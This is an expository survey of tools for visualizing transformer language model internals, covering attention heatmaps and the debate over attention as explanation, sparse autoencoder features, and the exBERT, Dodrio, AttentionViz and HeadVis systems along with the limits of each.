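# Visualizing the internals of transformer language models beyond attention heatmaps

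## Language models, learned features and the limits of attention maps

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. It generates text by choosing one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Training sets a transformer's numerical weights automatically, so nobody writes the rules it follows, and the intermediate results of its calculations are long lists of unlabeled numbers.

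Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a language model represent and how they affect its output. Much of this work relies on interactive systems that display part of a model's internals and let users search, filter and compare them. Many early systems visualized attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between words. Later ones show individual neurons, directions in the space of a model's internal states, or large sets of "features" that a second neural network extracts from the model.

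### One sentence through a transformer

In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), Jesse Vig gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the unfinished sentence "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. This sentence has nine, including the comma. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, called the embedding, in a table learned during training. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

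Each layer makes two additions. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for token *i* at layer *l* as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* the contribution of the attention heads and *f* the contribution of the feed-forward neurons.

An attention head moves information from some token positions to others. For the token "lazy", the head computes a query vector *q*, and for each token up to and including "lazy" a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. It compares the query with every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values:

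$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the number of components in each query and key vector. The head multiplies the average *r* by a final matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of "lazy". In this way, a head might bring over the information that the sentence mentions a fox. GPT-2 uses only the current token and those before it, while BERT, a 2018 Google model that many older tools examine, uses the whole input.

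The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies the outputs by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons' activations, one per neuron per token. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers per token.

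After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For this sentence, a competent model should give "dog" a high probability.

### What an attention heatmap plots

A head produces one weight for every pair of tokens, so its weights for a sentence fit in a square grid. Each row stands for a token that receives information, each column for a token that supplies it, and a darker cell means a larger weight. BertViz, the open-source tool that Vig's paper introduced, draws the same weights as lines. It lists the tokens twice, side by side, and connects each attending token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. A line's color identifies the head, and its thickness shows the weight.

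Some attention patterns are obvious at a glance. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), the lines for head 11 in GPT-2's layer 4 run mostly from each token to the one before it. Other heads in Vig's examples link the items of a list or the parts of an acronym. A "model view" shows every head as a thumbnail in a table, with layers as rows and heads as columns, so a person can scan for interesting shapes and click to enlarge them. A "neuron view" shows the individual numbers in the query and key vectors. Vig used it on a head whose attention weights decrease steadily with distance. The query vectors were almost identical for every word, and a few positions in the vectors seemed to account for most of the decrease.

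Vig's most suggestive finding concerned gender bias in GPT-2. Given the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the model wrote a continuation that implied "she" was the nurse. When the prompt ended in "He" instead, the continuation implied "he" was the doctor. In one attention head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". This pattern is a good lead, but it is not yet evidence that the head causes the bias, because BertViz gave no way to alter the head and see whether the continuation changed. Vig listed such manipulation as future work.

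A heatmap plots the attention weights *A* and leaves out the value vectors *v*. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of which tokens to move information from is completely separable from what a head reads there and how it writes the result. Two heads with identical heatmaps can therefore copy different information, such as the identity of the previous word in one head and only whether it was plural in the other. The size of the value vectors also matters. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, yet the heatmap makes the first cell far more prominent. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a correction for vector size among several proposed fixes. A line to "fox" also doesn't necessarily show a head reading information about foxes, because by the middle layers the residual stream at that position also holds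 information that earlier heads brought in from elsewhere.

Averaged attention maps can fail to show whether a model followed an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a model to use a particular word, and compares the runs in which the instruction works with those in which the word appears anyway. In the group where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. However, averaging over heads could hide one decisive head.

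### The dispute over attention as explanation

Vig's paper already cited a warning from Jain and Wallace (2019), who asked in *Attention is not Explanation* whether the words with high attention weights are the ones responsible for a prediction. They mainly studied recurrent networks (an older design that reads text word by word) with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

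Neither held up well. One of Jain and Wallace's importance measures used gradients, which track how sensitive the output is to each word, and another deleted words one at a time. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was around 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word independently, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the recurrent network mixes information from different words before attention operates, so the weight at a position no longer corresponds to the word there. Transformers also mix information between words, and they do so at every layer.

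For the other test, they searched for alternative attention weights that would not change the prediction. In one negative review, the model's attention fell on "waste", as a reader would hope. With another set of weights that favored "was", the score stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. Randomly shuffling the weights moved the score by a median of 0.006. But shuffling did change the predictions for hospital notes about diabetic patients, where a few words probably determine the prediction.

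Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights freely for each text, whereas a model computes them with a trained component. An average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single score, so many weightings can produce the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

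They proposed four tests. Fixing all attention weights to be equal barely hurt performance on two news datasets, so those datasets were unsuitable for testing attention. Retraining the same model from eight random starting points showed how much the weights vary by chance. They also trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. It succeeded, though these "adversarial" weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 (on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights evidently carried information about which words matter. On one of the four datasets, about anemia, the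 adversarial weights did as well as the original ones.

Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as an explanation. A *plausible* explanation makes sense to a person, while a *faithful* one reflects the computation that produced the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as a source of plausible explanations but conceded that their own results should give pause to anyone expecting faithful ones. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their importance measures were not ground truth and that the alternative weights might be unlikely under a model's own attention component. Neither side's main experiments used transformers, which have many heads in many layers, so the exact numbers do not carry over to them, but the caution about attention does. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), later contributors have argued that whether attention provides an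 explanation depends heavily on the task. BertViz's documentation now warns that attention weights do not necessarily explain predictions directly, and points users who want such explanations to other methods.

### From neurons to learned features

Attention maps can show where information moves between tokens, so the natural next step is to examine what that information is and what the layers compute from it. Individual neurons are difficult to use as the unit of analysis because many have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

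The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, meaning its own combination of neurons. Spaces with many dimensions have room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, and any given text involves few of the concepts, so the concepts seldom interfere with each other. If a layer responds to far more concepts than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to several. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports an example from real language models in which several neurons all respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to other things, but these differ from neuron to neuron,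 so only the phrase makes them all active together.

Superposition may not be the only reason a single neuron has several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in just one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two, so training would favor the neuron with two meanings even though nothing is in superposition.

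A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the original activation **x** from the result:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \operatorname{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

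ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and the encoder weights **w**ᵢ and bias *b*ᵢ determine when the feature is active. Training minimizes the squared difference between **x** and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations, each multiplied by the length of its direction vector.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations (3, 4), and the SAE has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two combinations reconstruct the activations exactly: 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. The feature activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favors the single feature. An encoder with weights (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1) and biases 0, 0 and −2 computes −1, −2 and 5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and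 the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This feature combines both neurons, so it may have a meaning even if neither neuron has one on its own.

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, called its top-activating examples, or an automated explanation, which is a short description that a language model writes from such passages. One feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. Researchers can test a feature's effect by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and observing how the output changes. If adding the bridge feature's direction makes the model write about the bridge, the direction can influence the output and is not only correlated with the topic.

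A feature can be easy to label and still be misinterpreted. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies. They class a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. A better label also predicts when the feature will be active on new text, including near misses. They cite a comparison in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on models with random weights sometimes got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. In another comparison, researchers steered a Llama model toward a chosen output language. A direction taken from simple differences between average activations scored 84.5, while the SAE equivalent scored 42.3, but the two used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. An inactive feature is also weak evidence that a concept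 is absent, since the SAE may have split the concept among several other features.

### What visual analytics contributes

In *Visualizing Transformers for NLP* (2020), Braşoveanu and Andonie examined around 50 papers on visualizing transformers. They divided the selected work into focused visualizations, which cover one subject such as attention, and holistic systems, which try to cover most of the model. They also noted that standard charting libraries had no ready-made functions for showing layers or feature spaces, so developers had to write much of that code from scratch.

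A system that covers several parts of a model usually needs coordinated views, which are linked displays where a selection in one updates the others. A person might circle a cluster of dots in a scatterplot, see the corresponding sentences in a list, and click one to see its attention pattern. This suits language models because text has to be read in order, while similarity between activations is easier to judge from a picture.

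Overview and detail is an older principle of interface design, in which the system shows the whole collection in coarse form and lets the user open any part of it. BertViz offered both in its model view and head view, though in 2019 Vig still hoped to combine the views in one interface. *AttentionViz* (2023) is built around the principle. It plots query and key vectors together to show all attention heads at once, and lets the user zoom in on a single head or input.

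Such a picture depends on projection, which turns points with hundreds or thousands of coordinates into dots on a plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the direction along which the points vary most as one axis, and the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation as the other. UMAP finds each point's near neighbors in the original space and arranges the dots to keep them together. Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to map the 4,096 features of one SAE together with the 512 of a smaller one. Both methods discard information, and distances on the plane can be wrong.

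These techniques matured on small collections. BERT-base, the smaller of the original BERT models, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so thumbnails of all 144 heads fit in one table. The largest sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Templeton and colleagues trained has 33,554,432 features, all from a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Showing 144 features at a time would take about 233,000 screens. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million to browse. But on average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token.

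## exBERT: searching a corpus for similar internal representations

BERT-base represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers at every layer. exBERT, an interactive tool from IBM Research and Harvard, helps users interpret such a vector by searching a large collection of sentences for the tokens with the most similar vectors. It displays these tokens in context and counts the features they share. If most of them are verbs, the user has some reason to think the model represents the original token as a verb. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020) combined this search with an attention display in the style of BertViz, because attention patterns are easy to misread if the user doesn't know what information the attended tokens' vectors contain.

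### The idea in LSTMVis

Two of exBERT's three developers had already built a similar tool for recurrent networks, which update a list of numbers, called the hidden state, after each word they read. In *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), the user selects a phrase and sets a threshold. The tool finds the set *S*₁ of hidden-state components that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then computes a matching set, *S*₂, for other stretches of text and ranks those stretches by the size of the overlap, |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂|. It lists the top 50, with colors for annotations such as part of speech.

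In a network trained on newspaper text, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, although they began with different words. Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool could not confirm or deny hypotheses suggested by such matches, so they separately computed the active components for every multi-word phrase in an annotated dataset. Projecting the results with PCA separated the noun phrases from the verb phrases. They also trained a network on an artificial language of nested parentheses, where the right answer was known. Searching for the components that were active at the fourth level of nesting returned other passages at that level.

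Strobelt and colleagues had also tried starting from an overview of the whole dataset, but projections and summary statistics revealed few interpretable patterns. They settled on starting from an example the user chooses, as exBERT does.

### How exBERT searches

The user types a sentence and chooses a model, a layer and one or more attention heads. Curved lines show the combined attention of the selected heads, and grids beside the text show each head's attention separately. With BERT, the user can also mask a token, which replaces it with the special marker used in training, where BERT has to predict the hidden word from the rest of the sentence. The marker's starting embedding contains nothing about the hidden word, so anything later layers represent about that word must come from the context.

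Before exBERT can search a corpus, a program called spaCy labels every word with its part of speech, its dependency relation (its grammatical role, such as direct object) and any named-entity type, such as person or place. The model then processes the corpus, and exBERT stores the resulting vectors for every layer in an index built with faiss, a library for fast similarity search. According to the documentation by Hoover and colleagues, storing these vectors can take many gigabytes, and corpus search works only for English.

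The first kind of search uses what the paper calls the token embedding. Here this means the layer's output for a token, not the starting value from the embedding table. exBERT compares the selected token's vector *u* with each corpus vector *v* by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, and returns the 50 best matches:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

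The second kind uses the outputs of the attention heads, before the layer's final matrix combines them. exBERT scales each head's output to length 1 and joins the outputs into one long vector. To search by a subset *H* of the heads, it sets the others to zero in the query. Since every head's output has the same length, the ranking depends only on the sum of the selected heads' similarities:

$$\text{score}(u,v)\propto\sum_{i\in H}\cos\left(h_i^{u},h_i^{v}\right)$$

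A token search therefore compares everything accumulated in the vector so far, while a head search compares only what the chosen heads contribute at that layer.

Both searches produce a list of sentences with the matching tokens highlighted. One histogram counts the labels of the matching tokens, and another counts the labels of the tokens they attend to most. For GPT-2, which predicts the next word, exBERT summarizes the token after each match instead.

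### The masked word "escape"

The paper's main example is "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city", with "escape" masked and *The Wizard of Oz* as the reference corpus. At layer 1, the best matches are mostly punctuation marks and determiners such as "the". The masked token attends mainly to itself, and Hoover and colleagues conclude that its vector contains no meaningful linguistic information yet. At layer 6 the matches still have no particular connection with verbs, but by layer 9 they are clearly verbs.

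Searching by head output finds verbs in much earlier layers than searching by the full embedding. One plausible reason is that, in the full embedding, the rest of the residual stream could outweigh what the heads have just added.

In the preprint, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) described this slightly differently, with some verbs among the matches at layer 5 and a clear majority at layer 6. But the preprint counts layers from 0, so these may be the sixth and seventh layers, which would fit the later version. After that, the matches briefly included more adpositions (prepositions and similar words). Verbs dominated again at the last layer, with candidates such as "pass", "see", "hear" and "breathe".

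### Grammatical patterns in individual heads

Hoover and colleagues also used exBERT to look for results from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). Clark and colleagues treated each head in BERT-base as a simple classifier that picks the word receiving the most attention. For grammatical relations, they scored these choices against expert annotations of *Wall Street Journal* sentences and compared the heads with the best rule of the form "always choose the word *n* places away". They also tested the heads on coreference, which means finding the earlier phrase that a word such as "she" refers to, and compared them with a small rule-based program.

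exBERT turned up heads with the same kinds of behavior. In the table, 5-3 means head 3 in layer 5, and the accuracies are those of Clark and colleagues.

| Pattern | Head shown in exBERT | Best head in Clark and colleagues | Accuracy of that head | Accuracy of the simple rule or program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and its auxiliary | 5-3 | 4-10 | 81.1% | 71.5% |
| Preposition and its object | 7-5 | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
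| Coreference | 5-5 | 5-4 | 65% | 69% |

The heads mostly differ between the two studies, and only the two coreference heads could be the same head under different numbering. For auxiliaries, the direction of attention also differs, running from the masked verb to "to" in exBERT's example and from the auxiliary to the verb in the best head of Clark and colleagues. So exBERT reproduced the general finding that some heads specialize in grammatical relations, but not the ranking of particular heads. The results for position matched more closely, since head 2-0 in the preprint attended to the following word in all 50 matches, and Clark and colleagues had also found heads in the early layers that attend mostly to the next token.

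In a more ambitious example from the preprint, Hoover and colleagues searched by all the layer 5 heads at the masked "escape", and 18 of the 50 matches attended most to a direct object, as "escape" does to "din". No single head produced this pattern. Searching by six heads that attended strongly to "din" mostly returned objects of prepositions, but searching by heads 6 and 9 together did return direct objects, along with some determiners. Hoover and colleagues suggested that such complex relations depend on combinations of heads. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies of BERT, described this evidence as limited to qualitative analysis. Twelve heads can form 4,095 combinations, so a pair found by exploring one sentence needs testing on others.

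The 2020 paper extended the analysis to the small version of GPT-2. Head 5-12 attends mainly to a preceding verb when a direct object comes next. Heads that respond to auxiliaries appear clearly only in layer 8. Heads in earlier layers confuse the "to" of "to escape" with the preposition "to", which suggests that they respond to the word itself rather than its grammatical role.

GPT-2's gender bias appears in its predictions but not in its attention patterns. After "The man visited the nurse and told", the model gave "her" a probability of 90% and "him" 6%. With "doctor" in place of "nurse", "him" rose to 68% and "her" fell to 18%. The attention patterns in the last three layers looked the same in both cases.

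### From similar contexts to a claim about the model

Hoover and colleagues evaluated exBERT only through these case studies. They provided links that reproduce each example, but no user study or measure of how often a pattern in the matches holds up. They acknowledged that a few neighbors of one token may not reflect the general behavior of a head or representation, and recommended statistical tests as a later step. LSTMVis does have usage figures, with about 19,500 page views in 300 days and roughly 10% of users trying the demo, but these show interest rather than whether people reached correct conclusions.

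In the "escape" example, the matches could be similar because of their surrounding words, not because they are verbs. The masked word comes between "to" and "the", where many words are verbs, so a vector that encoded only the surrounding words could have much the same neighbors. exBERT colors the words on either side of each match, so a user might notice that the contexts are alike. One could test the two explanations by masking a noun that follows "to", as in "went to school", and checking whether the matches are still verbs.

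The histograms also lack a baseline. If 20% of the tokens in a corpus are verbs, about 10 of 50 randomly chosen tokens will be verbs. Even 40 verbs among 50 matches would be weaker evidence if the matches came from nearly identical sentences, which is a risk when the corpus is a single novel.

A pattern can also depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT's last layer by looking at the examples that activated each one most, which later feature browsers also display. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a Wikipedia dataset began with dates, and those from novels described a character taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

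Random directions in the activation space seemed just as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences near each other. This clustering weakens the evidence from exBERT, since the nearest neighbors of almost any vector are likely to have something in common. What they share also doesn't necessarily correspond to a direction that means the same thing elsewhere in the space.

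A larger corpus does not necessarily solve this. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) interpreted image patches inside language models that accept images by finding each patch vector's nearest neighbors among the vectors of words in 2.99 million image captions. Across 15 models, GPT-5 judged an average of 68% of the patches interpretable from these neighbors, compared with 24% when the labels came from each model's own unembedding matrix. In a test on three models, the share of interpretable patches was 72% with all the word vectors and 67% with a random 1% of them. However, all the samples came from the same captions, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of text may have influenced the results.

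The annotations also limit what exBERT can show, because a histogram can only count labeled categories. exBERT's corpus had no coreference labels, so Hoover and colleagues could not check head 5-5's apparent role by searching. A model's categories may also differ from linguists' categories. Clark and colleagues found a head that connects possessives through the "'s", while the standard annotation connects them through a different word. A comparison with the standard labels would count this consistent behavior as an error.

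Cosine similarity can be misleading because a few very large components can dominate it. The vectors (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.998, but without the first component it is 0. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found this problem in the later layers of BERT, GPT-2 and two other models. Removing one of the 768 components in layer 11 of BERT changed the similarities between random pairs of tokens so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. The dominant components responded especially to periods and to the first position in the text. In GPT-2's final layer, these components had almost no effect on predictions.

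exBERT's nearest matches may be less vulnerable than random pairs, since the closest candidates probably have similar values for the dominant component, leaving the others to decide the order. Even so, its late-layer results would be more convincing if they survived standardization, which rescales every component to the same average and spread. With this correction, the similarities agreed better with human judgments of word meaning in nearly all layers. Krojer and colleagues checked for dominant components in their own data and found no systematic evidence of them.

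Even if the vector represents "verb", the model might not use that information. exBERT lets users mask input words, but not edit a vector and observe the effect. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made such edits to BERT's last layer in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, removed the directions the classifiers relied on, and repeated this until prediction failed. BERT's accuracy at guessing masked words fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. A classifier could also detect the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, but removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

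Elazar and colleagues used a method that removed 240 directions to erase 12 part-of-speech categories, and it probably removed other information too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, needed to remove only 12. On unmasked text, one of their methods reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9% and the other reduced it to 90.2%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In a breakdown by category, which seems to rest on few examples, most of the loss in accuracy was on function words such as determiners, and accuracy on verbs did not fall.

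## Dodrio and HeadVis: finding attention heads worth studying

exBERT users have to choose a layer and a head themselves, and BERT-base offers 144 heads. Checking them all by eye would take a long time. A 30-token sentence produces 144 × 30 × 30 = 129,600 attention weights, and the next sentence produces a new set. Dodrio (2021), from Georgia Tech, and HeadVis (2026), from Anthropic, both calculate a few numbers for each head and plot all the heads together, so users can start with the unusual ones. Dodrio's numbers show how closely a head's attention matches grammatical relations and emotionally loaded words. Those in HeadVis describe the patterns of attention that a head produces on ordinary text, and users then work out what the head is doing.

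### How Dodrio scores a head

Wang, Turko and Chau (2021), in *DODRIO*, give each head a syntactic score, a semantic score and an importance score.

For the syntactic score *n*, Dodrio follows Clark and colleagues and treats the word that receives the most attention as the predicted grammatical partner. It compares these predictions with human annotations or an automatic parser's output, then calculates the head's accuracy for each type of relation, such as verb and direct object. The highest of these accuracies is the score.

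For the semantic score *m*, Dodrio adds up the attention that each token receives from all the tokens in the sentence. It then uses cosine similarity to compare these totals with the sentiment score of each token:

$$m = \cos(s, t), \qquad s_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$$

Here *t* is the list of sentiment scores. Suppose "a fresh view" has scores of 0, 1 and 0. If the three words receive total attention of 0.3, 2.4 and 0.3, *m* is about 0.98. If each receives 1, *m* is still 0.58, so a middling *m* doesn't mean that a head attends more to emotional words. For datasets without sentiment scores, Dodrio uses saliency, an estimate of how much each token contributed to the model's prediction.

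The importance score *c* is a head's largest attention weight in a text, averaged over the dataset. Users can instead choose a score that sums the model's sensitivity to each of the head's attention weights.

Dodrio draws the heads as a grid of circles. Each circle's hue depends on *m* − *n* and runs from blue for syntactic heads through purple to red for semantic ones. The larger of *m* and *n* sets the darkness, and *c* sets the size. A head with *m* = 0.2 and *n* = 0.8 is fairly dark blue. A head with 0.8 for both is dark purple, and one with 0.1 for both is pale purple.

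### A film review in Dodrio

Clicking a circle loads that head into the other views. The dependency view draws the sentence's grammatical relations as arcs above the words. The semantic attention graph shows each token as a node, with darker nodes for more salient tokens and arrows for the attention weights. Hovering over a word highlights its links in both views. Users can hide weak arrows and arrange the tokens freely, in reading order, or in a ring. They can pick a sentence from a UMAP projection of the dataset or from a table that lists the true and predicted labels.

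The main example comes from SST2, a collection of film reviews labeled as positive or negative. In it, a reviewer praises a coming-of-age film for avoiding the usual clichés and mockery of the genre "as it provides a fresh view of an old type". A reader can tell that "it" means the film, not the genre, because the reviewer likes the film and criticizes the genre. Wang and colleagues chose head 7 in layer 1 because its color marked it as semantic. When they hovered over "it", they saw strong attention to "film", and they took this as support for the idea that consistent sentiment helps identify what a pronoun refers to.

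One sentence can't establish this. The head might attend to "film" from many words because it is the main noun, or it might attend to "film" more than "genre" for reasons unrelated to sentiment. A simple check would be to change the ending to "the genre as it existed in the 1980s", so that "it" refers to the genre. The semantic score can't establish it either, because it measures attention to emotional words, not to pronouns.

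Wang and colleagues also used another dataset, the Penn Treebank, which has human annotations of grammar. A comparison view shows several heads, one per row, and marks the relations that each head identifies correctly. After looking at various sentences, the researchers noticed that head 9 in layer 3 attends to nouns and the words grouped with them.

Wang and colleagues also compared BERT with DistilBERT, a smaller model with half as many layers. In DistilBERT all the circles were the same size, because every importance score was close to 1, and the later layers were paler than BERT's. The researchers suggested that DistilBERT might have learned a different kind of linguistic knowledge, which a quantitative experiment could test. They planned a user study of Dodrio but had not run one.

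### What the scores can miss

An importance score near 1 means that a head usually concentrates its attention on one token, but that token might not matter to the output. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the marker that separates or ends passages. Changing the attention to this marker has little effect on the output in those layers. They suspect that a head attends to the marker when its usual function doesn't apply. Head 8-10, for example, links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and most words other than nouns attend to the marker in this head. If the marker counts toward Dodrio's default importance score, a head whose function rarely applies could get a large circle. The sensitivity option should avoid this problem.

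The syntactic score has no baseline, so a head can score highly on a relation that is easy to guess. For particles, such as "up" in "gave up", choosing the previous word was right 91.4% of the time in the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used. A head that only attended to the previous word would score at least 0.91 on that text and appear as a dark blue circle. The best head for particles reached 99.1%, only 7.7 points above that baseline, while the direct-object head was 46.8 points above its own. Ranking heads by their improvement over such baselines would put the direct-object head well ahead.

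Keeping only each head's best relation also makes heads look better at grammar than they are. In the same study, the best single head was right 34.5% of the time over all relations, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, similarly found heads that specialized in particular relations, but none that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial rule. Clark and colleagues reached 77% by training a small classifier on the attention of all the heads together with ordinary word vectors. Much of the grammatical information is therefore in the combination, which a grid of separate scores cannot show.

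### AttentionViz: many sentences in one picture

Dodrio's scores cover a dataset, but its detailed views show one sentence at a time. *AttentionViz* instead plots the queries and keys from 200 sentences, about 10,000 points for each head. Ideally, a query lies close to the keys it attends to most.

The raw vectors don't always work this way, because attention depends on their lengths as well as their directions, and the queries may form a cluster far from the keys. Two adjustments help without changing the attention weights. Adding the same vector *t* to every key gives

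$$q\cdot(k_j+t)=q\cdot k_j+q\cdot t$$

The extra term is the same for every key, so it disappears when softmax converts the scores into weights. AttentionViz can therefore shift the keys until they have the same center as the queries. It can also multiply every query by a number and divide every key by the same number. With sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation between distance and the query-key product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be ideal. The distances seem to have been measured before the projection to two dimensions.

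Some shapes were easy to spot in a table of all 144 plots, such as the spirals formed by several heads in BERT's layer 3. Coloring the points by position showed that words later in a sentence lay closer to the middle of the spiral, and the attention lines for single sentences confirmed that one of these heads attended mainly to the next token. In GPT-2, many heads attended mostly to the first token, a pattern that two of the experts who tried the tool noticed themselves.

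The experts liked the overview, but one asked how to know whether to trust the shapes that methods such as UMAP produce. Others worried that so many plots could be overwhelming, or wanted a quicker way to label heads. Like a heatmap, AttentionViz leaves out the value vectors.

### How HeadVis breaks down a head

Researchers already studied neurons and features by examining what activates them across a large and varied collection of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) starts from this method, but heads are more difficult because each one produces a weight for every pair of tokens and performs two separable calculations. The QK (query-key) circuit determines which tokens attend to which, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what information the head takes from the attended token and what it adds to the attending token's residual stream.

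Users begin with a scatter plot of all the heads and choose what its axes and colors represent, such as the layer or a measure of how evenly a head spreads its attention. Selecting a head opens passages grouped by its largest attention weight. Each token's color shows the most attention it pays to any other token, and hovering over it shows where that attention goes. Anthropic's public code, *headvis*, takes samples from ten bands of activation, so users can also look at weak examples. It excludes the first token when finding the largest weight, which should keep heavy attention to that token, as seen in GPT-2, from dominating the results.

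To explain why one token attends to another, HeadVis uses QK attribution, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe in detail. Before softmax, and ignoring a scaling factor and the effect of position, the attention score is

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

where *x* is the residual stream at each of the two tokens. A sparse autoencoder, or a similar method, can rewrite each *x* as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for every pair of features:

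$$f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\;\mathbf{d}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

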